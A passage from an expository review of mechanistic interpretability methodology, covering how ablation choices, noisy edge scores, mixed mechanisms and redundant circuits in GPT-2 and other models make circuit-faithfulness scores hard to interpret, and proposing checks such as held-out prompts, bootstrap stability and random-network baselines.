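| Work out a percentage for each prompt and then average, instead of averaging the logit differences first | Much higher |

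Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, so the test that best fits their account ablates connections and treats each word position separately. The median faithfulness score in that test was well over 100%.

The replacement values also determine what a score of zero means. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the entire model with mean activations, the model answered correctly about a third of the time, the same as guessing. With resampled activations, it was never correct, because the replacements always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport.

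Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to compute that too. Mean ablation supplies this information, so the circuit only has to identify the right name.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with one of the two tiny transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC. The transformer calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. A circuit must include that edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling, which leaves them intact. ACDC seemed to do badly because Conmy and colleagues had searched with resampling but compared the result with the circuit for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues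 used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, ACDC and two other methods all recovered the circuit perfectly.

A single faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how they obtained it. The evidence for a circuit is stronger if it scores well under several types of ablation. If the scores differ, the difference may show which information the circuit was getting from the rest of the model.

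### When the worse circuit scores higher

Scores that vary with the test could still put circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked whether they do. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, because a smaller circuit would be expected to preserve less of the behaviour. For each circuit they measured two things:

- F, the faithfulness score, is how closely the circuit's predicted probabilities match the model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence with the sign reversed so that higher is better.
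- Q, the held-out behaviour, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts. On the year task, any later year counts as correct.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower Q has the higher F, so someone choosing by faithfulness score would pick the worse circuit.

Geng and colleagues first made circuits without using a discovery method. They took published circuits for four tasks and replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit with components from outside it. One of the tasks, which is new here, requires GPT-2 small to write the letters of an acronym. The table shows the percentage of pairs of edited circuits that F misranked under each kind of ablation.

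| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Later year | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On the year task, zero ablation misranked more than half of the circuit pairs. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher score was right 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

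However, Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resampled activations. The high rates for mean and zero ablation may therefore partly reflect Miller and colleagues' finding that different ablations require a circuit to do different things. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q with zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method. The resampling column is the fairest test because F and Q use the same kind of ablation there, and its rates were between 4% and 8%.

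Ten InterpBench models, whose circuits are known, provide separate evidence against zero ablation. Geng and colleagues made 1,769 comparisons between the known circuits and edited versions of them. F misranked 50 of these pairs with resampling, 84 with means and 539 with zeros. In one model, zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the pairs, and the circuit with the higher score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Because zero ablation often ranks an edited circuit above the one the model was trained to contain, it is a poor guide to the mechanism, even if one can say that it poses a different task.

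Published circuits are not always good references either. With resampling, the Mary and John circuit gave the model's answer on 99% of held-out prompts, but the Python documentation circuit did so on only 34%. Three of the four automatic methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average.

### Choosing between discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods 30 times each on the same tasks, with different samples of prompts, and compared the circuits that each method found. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs for the four tasks with published circuits. The last column shows how much lower Q was, on average, for the circuit with the higher score.

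| Discovery method | Resampling | Mean | Zero | Average loss with resampling (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 | 1.8 |
| With integrated gradients | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 | 0.9 |
| Learned mask | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 | 2.0 |

With resampling, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These error rates are higher than those for the edited circuits, probably because circuits from the same method tend to be similar in quality and so are harder to rank.

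The losses were mostly small. Half of the misranked pairs in the resampling column differed by 0.67 points or less in Q, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 held-out prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. A difference that small could easily come from the choice of prompts. F and Q also measure slightly different things. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in probability can flip the top answer, so F and Q can rank two similar circuits differently without either measure being wrong.

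Changing the scoring formula did not solve the problem. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across all three ablations, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference all favored the worse circuit, although choosing it lost 5 points or more in only 144 of those. Agreement between several scores is weak evidence that they favor the better circuit when they all come from the same ablated run. It is more useful to compare the final candidates on prompts not used to find or score them, and to treat small differences as ties.

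### Kept parts with changed inputs

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components also receive signals from outside the circuit. Ablation replaces those signals, so the components compute on inputs they would not get in the intact model.

Suppose a neuron in the circuit computes max(x + c − 4, 0), where x is a signal from inside the circuit and c comes from a component outside it. In the intact model, x is 2 and c is always about 5, so the neuron outputs about 3. Zero ablation sets c to 0, and the output falls to max(2 − 4, 0) = 0. Another circuit might replace this neuron with one that contributes only 1 but does not depend on c. That circuit would score higher under zero ablation, even though it leaves out the neuron that contributes more in the intact model. Mean ablation would keep c near 5 and avoid this error. Resampling can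 cause a similar error when c varies, because a value that is normal in one prompt may not suit another.

To test this explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovered circuits. In each, the two circuits differed by at least 0.5 points in Q, and the score was wrong on both sets of prompts. The researchers left the circuits alone but restored some of the signals from outside to the values they have in the intact model:

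1. Group the ablated connections by the component that receives them.
2. Choose some of these groups at random, between 5% and 80% of them, and restore their signals.
3. Calculate the faithfulness of both circuits again and check whether the better one now scores higher.
4. Repeat for up to 50 selections, and test the ones that succeed on the held-out prompts.

In 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling, at least one selection ranked the circuits correctly on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough in 60 cases.

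The result supports the explanation, but 96% is not an estimate of how often context distortion causes misranking, because Geng and colleagues chose the cases and counted a case as repaired if any of up to 50 attempts worked. Some attempts might succeed by luck, since two circuits can be ranked in only two orders, although luck is less likely when the same selection also works on new prompts. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute by itself.

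Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q is also limited, because it measures whether a circuit gives the model's answers, and a circuit can do that without using the model's mechanism. They found that the faithfulness score sometimes selects the circuit that behaves less like the model, but their study cannot show how often the one that behaves more like the model is the right circuit.

### Circuits that change with the data

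The circuit researchers find may depend on which prompts they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured how much that estimate varied in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

Part of the variation comes from the model. The effect of patching a single edge in GPT-2 small differed considerably from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of around half the mean. Estimating these effects with gradients added more noise, and the standard deviation was then often larger than the mean. Discovery methods average the scores over prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages, so a small change in an average can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

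Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure the effect on whole circuits. They made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 edges each would mean about 72 shared edges.

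Circuits from newly generated datasets had an average index of 0.79, and those from paraphrased prompts 0.80. The bootstrap may lower the index more because each new dataset leaves out roughly a third of the original prompts and repeats others. Méloux and colleagues suggest reporting the bootstrap index with every circuit, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The settings of the method can matter even more. On the Mary and John sentences in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two variants of the same method found circuits of six and nine edges with only one edge in common. However, both circuits disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so neither explained much. The year task is a better example. Two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, and the circuits disagreed with the model on 20% and 19% of prompts. They were about equally good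 by this measure, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of edges to the other.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced part of this instability by improving the edge scores. Integrated gradients with interpolated inputs multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. This is inaccurate when the activation changes faster in some steps than in others. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each gradient by the change in that step:

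score = Σ_k (gradient at step k) × (change in activation during step k)

In an example based on theirs, an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 in three steps, where the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3. Integrated gradients multiplies the total rise by the average gradient, giving 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9, which would rank this edge above one with a true effect of 1. The new formula gives 2/3.

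In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, the new formula produced circuits that overlapped across samples at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. Some of the instability therefore comes from avoidable noise in the scoring, and removing it makes a result easier to repeat but not necessarily more accurate.

### Extreme scores on single prompts

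A circuit that is faithful on average may do badly on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores for the Mary and John circuit spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They worried that large errors in both directions were cancelling out in the average.

Wu and colleagues trace the extreme values mainly to division. Their version of faithfulness compares how much the output changes between the counterfactual and original prompts:

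unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the model's output)|

An unfaithfulness of 0 is perfect. Suppose the model's output differs by 0.50 between the two prompts and the circuit's differs by 0.30. The unfaithfulness is then 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. If the model's output differs by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but the unfaithfulness is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. On agreement sentences in GPT-2 small, the prompts with the worst scores tended to be those that barely changed the model's output, and on those prompts the gap between circuit and model tended to be small.

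The score for a single prompt can also change sharply as the circuit grows. For one agreement sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges, but it rose to about 80 when Wu and colleagues added more edges. This can happen if an edge that favours the right answer enters the circuit before another that opposes it. A good score at one size may therefore reflect opposing effects that happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues suggest also reporting the worst score among circuits of that size or larger.

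Circuits did capture a smaller share of the behaviour on prompts with small effects, so division is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when the total effect is small, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the minor edges contribute about the same. The minor edges that the circuit leaves out therefore make up a larger share of the total.

Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign, which seems right for the extreme scores. The variation is also a reason to average the effects over prompts before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, so that a few tiny denominators don't dominate the result. But an average can hide prompts on which the model has a clear preference and the circuit gets it wrong. To find those prompts, researchers need to check the undivided gap for each prompt, or whether the circuit and the model give the same answer.

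### One score, two mechanisms

Averages can also hide that a model uses different circuits for different prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts with various sentence patterns. The circuits fell into two groups according to the pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on a prompt beginning "The teachers the parent". The probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one fell from 0.12 to −0.22, so the wrong form was now more likely. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement sentences, which may be one reason their circuits seemed fairly stable under rewording.

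They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. That seems too pessimistic on this evidence, because if many sentence patterns share two groups of circuits, there may be far fewer mechanisms than phrasings.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a single circuit for a dataset with two mechanisms would score poorly, as one might expect. They mixed two tasks. One was addition. In the other, each prompt listed which object was in which box, and the model had to name the object in one of the boxes. They found circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with edge attribution patching and integrated gradients, keeping 5% of the edges each time.

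| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for addition and boxes failed on each other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. Yet the circuit found for the mixture scored at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% were in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. It was essentially two circuits put together, but its faithfulness scores didn't show this, and scoring each task separately wouldn't have helped because it did well on both.

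Finding circuits on different parts of the data and testing each on the others does expose it. Rai and colleagues did this within single tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or kind of item. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 pairs. In 86, the transfer worked in one direction only, and in 7 it failed both ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

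The seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. Success in only one direction may mean that one computation includes the other, as when a circuit for adding three numbers can also add two. Counting shared edges would have been a poor substitute for these tests, because the median Jaccard index differed little between pairs that failed both ways (0.45) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54).

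### Grouping the prompts first

Researchers usually do not know in advance where to divide a dataset. Rai and colleagues therefore propose adding a grouping step before circuit discovery, and tested one way of doing it:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of marks to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar numbers.
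4. Find a circuit for each group with an ordinary discovery method.
5. Test every circuit on held-out prompts of all kinds, one prompt at a time.

Rai and colleagues tried this on a mixture of Mary and John prompts and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small. Without access to the task labels, the method produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Circuits from the repeated-sequence groups had high faithfulness on repeated sequences and close to zero faithfulness on almost all of the Mary and John prompts. The other circuits showed the reverse. When they divided the prompts at random instead, every circuit worked about equally well on both tasks. This comparison matters because any division of a dataset will produce somewhat different circuits.

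The method was less reliable within a single task. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed both ways, it mostly put the two variants in different groups. The resulting circuits separated the variants clearly in four pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random groups showed a separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, its groups were not consistently better than random ones. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of groups to the known number of variants, because the automatic choice split these smaller datasets into too many groups.

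The groups inherit any errors in the edge scores, which are gradient estimates and especially noisy for single prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat each group as a hypothesis about which prompts share a mechanism, to be tested by checking which held-out prompts its circuit can handle.

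## Why several different explanations can pass the same tests

Rai and colleagues found that one faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms. It is also possible for two circuits with almost no edges in common to both score perfectly on the same task and prompts, so we can't tell from the score which of them the model uses.

### Two circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for such pairs. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 small that complete the Mary and John sentences, using a learned mask over the model's edges:

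1. Train a mask to find a small circuit that does the task by itself and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do it. Call this circuit A.
2. Train a second mask in the same way, but add a penalty for edges that A already uses. This gives circuit B.
3. Test each circuit with all other edges set to zero. A prompt counts as correct if the right name is more probable than the wrong one.

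The penalty in step 2 is

overlap = (1/N) · Σ w_e

where N is the number of edges in the model, w_e is the new mask's weight for edge e, between 0 and 1, and the sum covers only the edges in A.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Together the circuits contain 2,351 different edges and share 96 of them (4.1%). Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two circuits from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. A and B had a much higher overlap in whole components, at 64.2%, so they differ more in their connections than in which heads and MLP blocks they contain.

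Chen and colleagues then repeated the search to get 20 circuits, with an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20. On grammar tests and the Python documentation task, they found pairs of circuits that overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies above 91%.

They conclude that GPT-2 has no single privileged circuit for a task, and that the computation is spread over many partly redundant pathways. They support this with a counting argument. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 edges out of 20. If these choices could have only 1,000 distinguishable effects on the model's output, at least two of them would be indistinguishable. A real model has far more possible circuits.

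The argument assumes that the effects of edges add up, which is only roughly true in a transformer. It also proves only that two circuits would match each other, and assumes that they match the full model.

### Working alone and working in the model

Chen and colleagues also say that the different circuits are already active when the model runs normally, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between the two names. If B were a separate working mechanism, it should still have been able to do the task.

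The 96 shared edges may be essential, in which case the two circuits have a common core. Or B may do the task only when the rest of the model is switched off, in which case the intact model may not use B. The training also favoured this result, because it rewarded A for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task.

They searched for the smallest set of edges that still worked, starting from 11 that several circuits shared. The smallest they found had three edges and reached 86.7% accuracy. These edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

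But head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, so in the intact model it lowers the logit of "Mary". The test conditions suggest how it could produce the right answer on its own. With zero ablation, the head's queries and keys receive no information about the prompt, so it must attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary".

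Suppose, using invented numbers, that the head lowers a name's logit by 14 times the attention on it. The prompt has 14 tokens, so equal attention lowers "John" by 2 and "Mary" by 1, which leaves "Mary" with the higher logit. If half the attention were on "Mary", as might happen in the intact model, the head would lower "Mary" by 7. On this account, the isolated circuit solves the task by counting names, while in the full model the same head lowers the logit of the right answer.

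Another experiment also suggests that the intact model does not use the chain to do the task. Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the full model in every combination. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. In a chain, cutting one link breaks the connection, so a second cut should make no further difference. The edges must therefore have other roles in the full model.

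They take the single-edge results as evidence that no edge is essential. However, when they removed all three edges from the circuits already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded these edges from the search, it no longer found any circuit with accuracy above 80%. They found accurate circuits again after splitting the prompts by the order of the names. The right answer is always the first name in one half and always the second in the other, so a circuit could succeed by choosing a name by its position, without detecting which name was repeated.

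How strict the test is also matters. When edge pruning only required a circuit to favour the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it required a circuit to match the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter target rules out many of the alternatives, but it doesn't make the circuit unique.

A small circuit with perfect accuracy under zero ablation is not necessarily the only one, and researchers should stop treating it as unique. The experiments are much weaker evidence that GPT-2 runs many complete mechanisms side by side.

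### Heads that act only after damage

Backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates other heads, are a different kind of redundancy. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating GPT-2 small's three name movers changed the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because the eight backup name movers compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone.

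A perfectly dormant backup looks exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model, so no score based on ablating or taking gradients for one head at a time can tell them apart. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head twice:

score(u) = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

Here u is the head under test and S is a set of heads already known to matter. The effect measures how much the model's logits change, giving more weight to probable words. A backup head might have an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 0.8 after S is removed, so its score would be the difference, 0.7. A head with an effect of 0.6 in both cases would score zero, even though it matters.

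When S was the three name movers, the score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model, a version of attribution patching, did so 67% of the time. A more specialised measure, the change in each head's direct effect on the two names, did so 97% of the time, but using it requires knowing in advance which answers to compare.

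Damage to the model alone does not explain the result. Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave only 40%. In another test, they removed the name movers but held the heads they had identified at their ordinary outputs, so that those heads could not respond. The logit difference fell sharply, which is good evidence that these heads carry out the repair.

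The method requires a correct partial circuit to start from, and it shows how the model behaves after damage. The backups matter for predicting the effect of removing a component, but much less for explaining how the undamaged model picks "Mary".

### What would single out one circuit

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the data that could be collected. Similarly, a circuit explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example in which more than one explanation passes. Two components, P and Q, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either component is 1. Ablation sets a component to 0.

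| | Output for inputs 0 and 1 | Output for input 0 with P set to 1 | Output for input 0 with Q set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with P only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with Q only | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful by the usual test, shown in the first column of results. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because two circuits tie for smallest and each misses half of the mechanism. Setting P and Q separately to 1 identifies the complete circuit. We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding them in a large model, where redundant pathways may depend on the prompt, is an unsolved problem.

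Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. In this network, they found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed.

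The researchers then interpreted each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and counted any set of labels that fitted the activations as valid. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations across all the circuits of a network with six hidden neurons.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping in values from another input, as *MIB* did for the carry in addition. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. This kind of intervention would have separated the circuits in the table, but it did not distinguish between the two algorithms here.

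Some of these explanations differ very little. In another of their networks, one explanation labels a neuron "both inputs are 1" and another labels the same neuron "not both inputs are 1", which is the same information with 0 and 1 swapped. Other explanations differ in which neurons they involve, so merging the near-duplicates doesn't solve the problem.

It is unclear whether a language model would have more or fewer circuit interpretations than these small networks, because it is much larger but also learns far more tasks. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But it fell when the networks had to learn several logic functions at once, at least up to four.

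### Explanations of untrained networks

A method can also produce an explanation where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

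Méloux and colleagues review similar results in AI interpretability. Heatmaps can still look plausible after researchers randomise a model's weights. Probes can recover information from random embeddings with high accuracy, and sparse autoencoders can find seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers. Causal methods that match an algorithm to a network can also succeed on random networks.

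In their own experiments, they trained probes on BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

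Layers with random weights can pass on much of the information in the words, enough for a probe to use. A finding that a layer contains information about sentiment may therefore be true without being evidence that training put it there.

Comparing trained layers with layers that have random weights can also strengthen a result. Probes for the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160M explained about 45% of the variation using the token embeddings alone. This fell to about 38% after random layers but rose slightly after trained ones. By the last layers, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random ones.

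To make such comparisons routine, Méloux and colleagues propose a simple test. Apply the same method to B random networks and count the number k that score at least as well as the trained one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks scores as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Besides using random weights, researchers can randomise a single block, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, and each comparison tests something different. Under the proposal, they should also state which kinds of explanation they considered and how uncertain the result is, and report every explanation consistent with the evidence.

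Most of these checks are easy to run, so there is little reason to omit them. But outperforming a random network is a weak test. Circuits A and B from GPT-2 might both pass it, and we still wouldn't know which of them, if either, describes the intact model.

### A limit on attribution scores

For attribution, part of the difficulty is provable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties, which integrated gradients and SHAP both have:

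- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem assumes that features can vary continuously and that the baseline extends beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input. It also assumes that the model could be any of a broad class of functions, including simple piecewise linear ones. Neural networks normally satisfy this.

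Suppose someone wants to use the scores to decide how the model responds when a feature changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls. Under these assumptions, every rule based only on the scores satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case rates of correct decisions for models of the two kinds. Guessing at random gives a sum of exactly 1.

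Two hypothetical models each have one input, x, which is 10, and a baseline of 0. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 5 at x = 10 and keeps rising. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 7 at x = 8, then falls to 5 at x = 10 and keeps falling. Completeness requires the input's score to be 5 in both models, but a small increase in x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, since the output may depend on only one of them.

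The plain gradient, which is not complete, does answer this question for small enough changes. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

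The same reasoning applies to a component if we treat its activation as the input. Integrated gradients can still be used to estimate the effect of activation patching, because patching measures the effect of the whole change from one activation to another. In the example, the output changes by 5 between the baseline and the input, but that 5 shouldn't be read as a prediction about small changes.

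Methods trained for a stated task can fall outside the theorem. For instance, the scores from a learned mask such as Matryoshka Attribution don't have to add up to the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a precisely defined question more directly, by running the model many times on changed inputs. Activation patching does much the same for components. But methods outside the theorem can still produce more than one answer. Chen and colleagues trained their masks for a stated task and found 20 different circuits.

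### One circuit or a family of them

Researchers usually write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one. Someone who believes the model implements one particular algorithm can keep looking for it, but Méloux and colleagues argue that this person has the most reason to care about identifiability, because the evidence must rule out every competing explanation.

The alternative is to accept a family of circuits and judge them by whether they help predict or control the model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison does not fit circuits closely, because the circuits with only P and only Q give the same output on every ordinary input but different outputs when someone sets P to 1. They are equivalent only on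 the tests researchers have chosen.

A family of circuits is therefore best understood as the set of explanations that the tests have not ruled out, and further interventions may narrow it. How far to narrow it depends on the purpose. Either A or B will do as a smaller network that completes the Mary and John sentences, but predicting what GPT-2 will do after an edit to head 10.7 requires a circuit that has passed tests of that kind of change in the full model.
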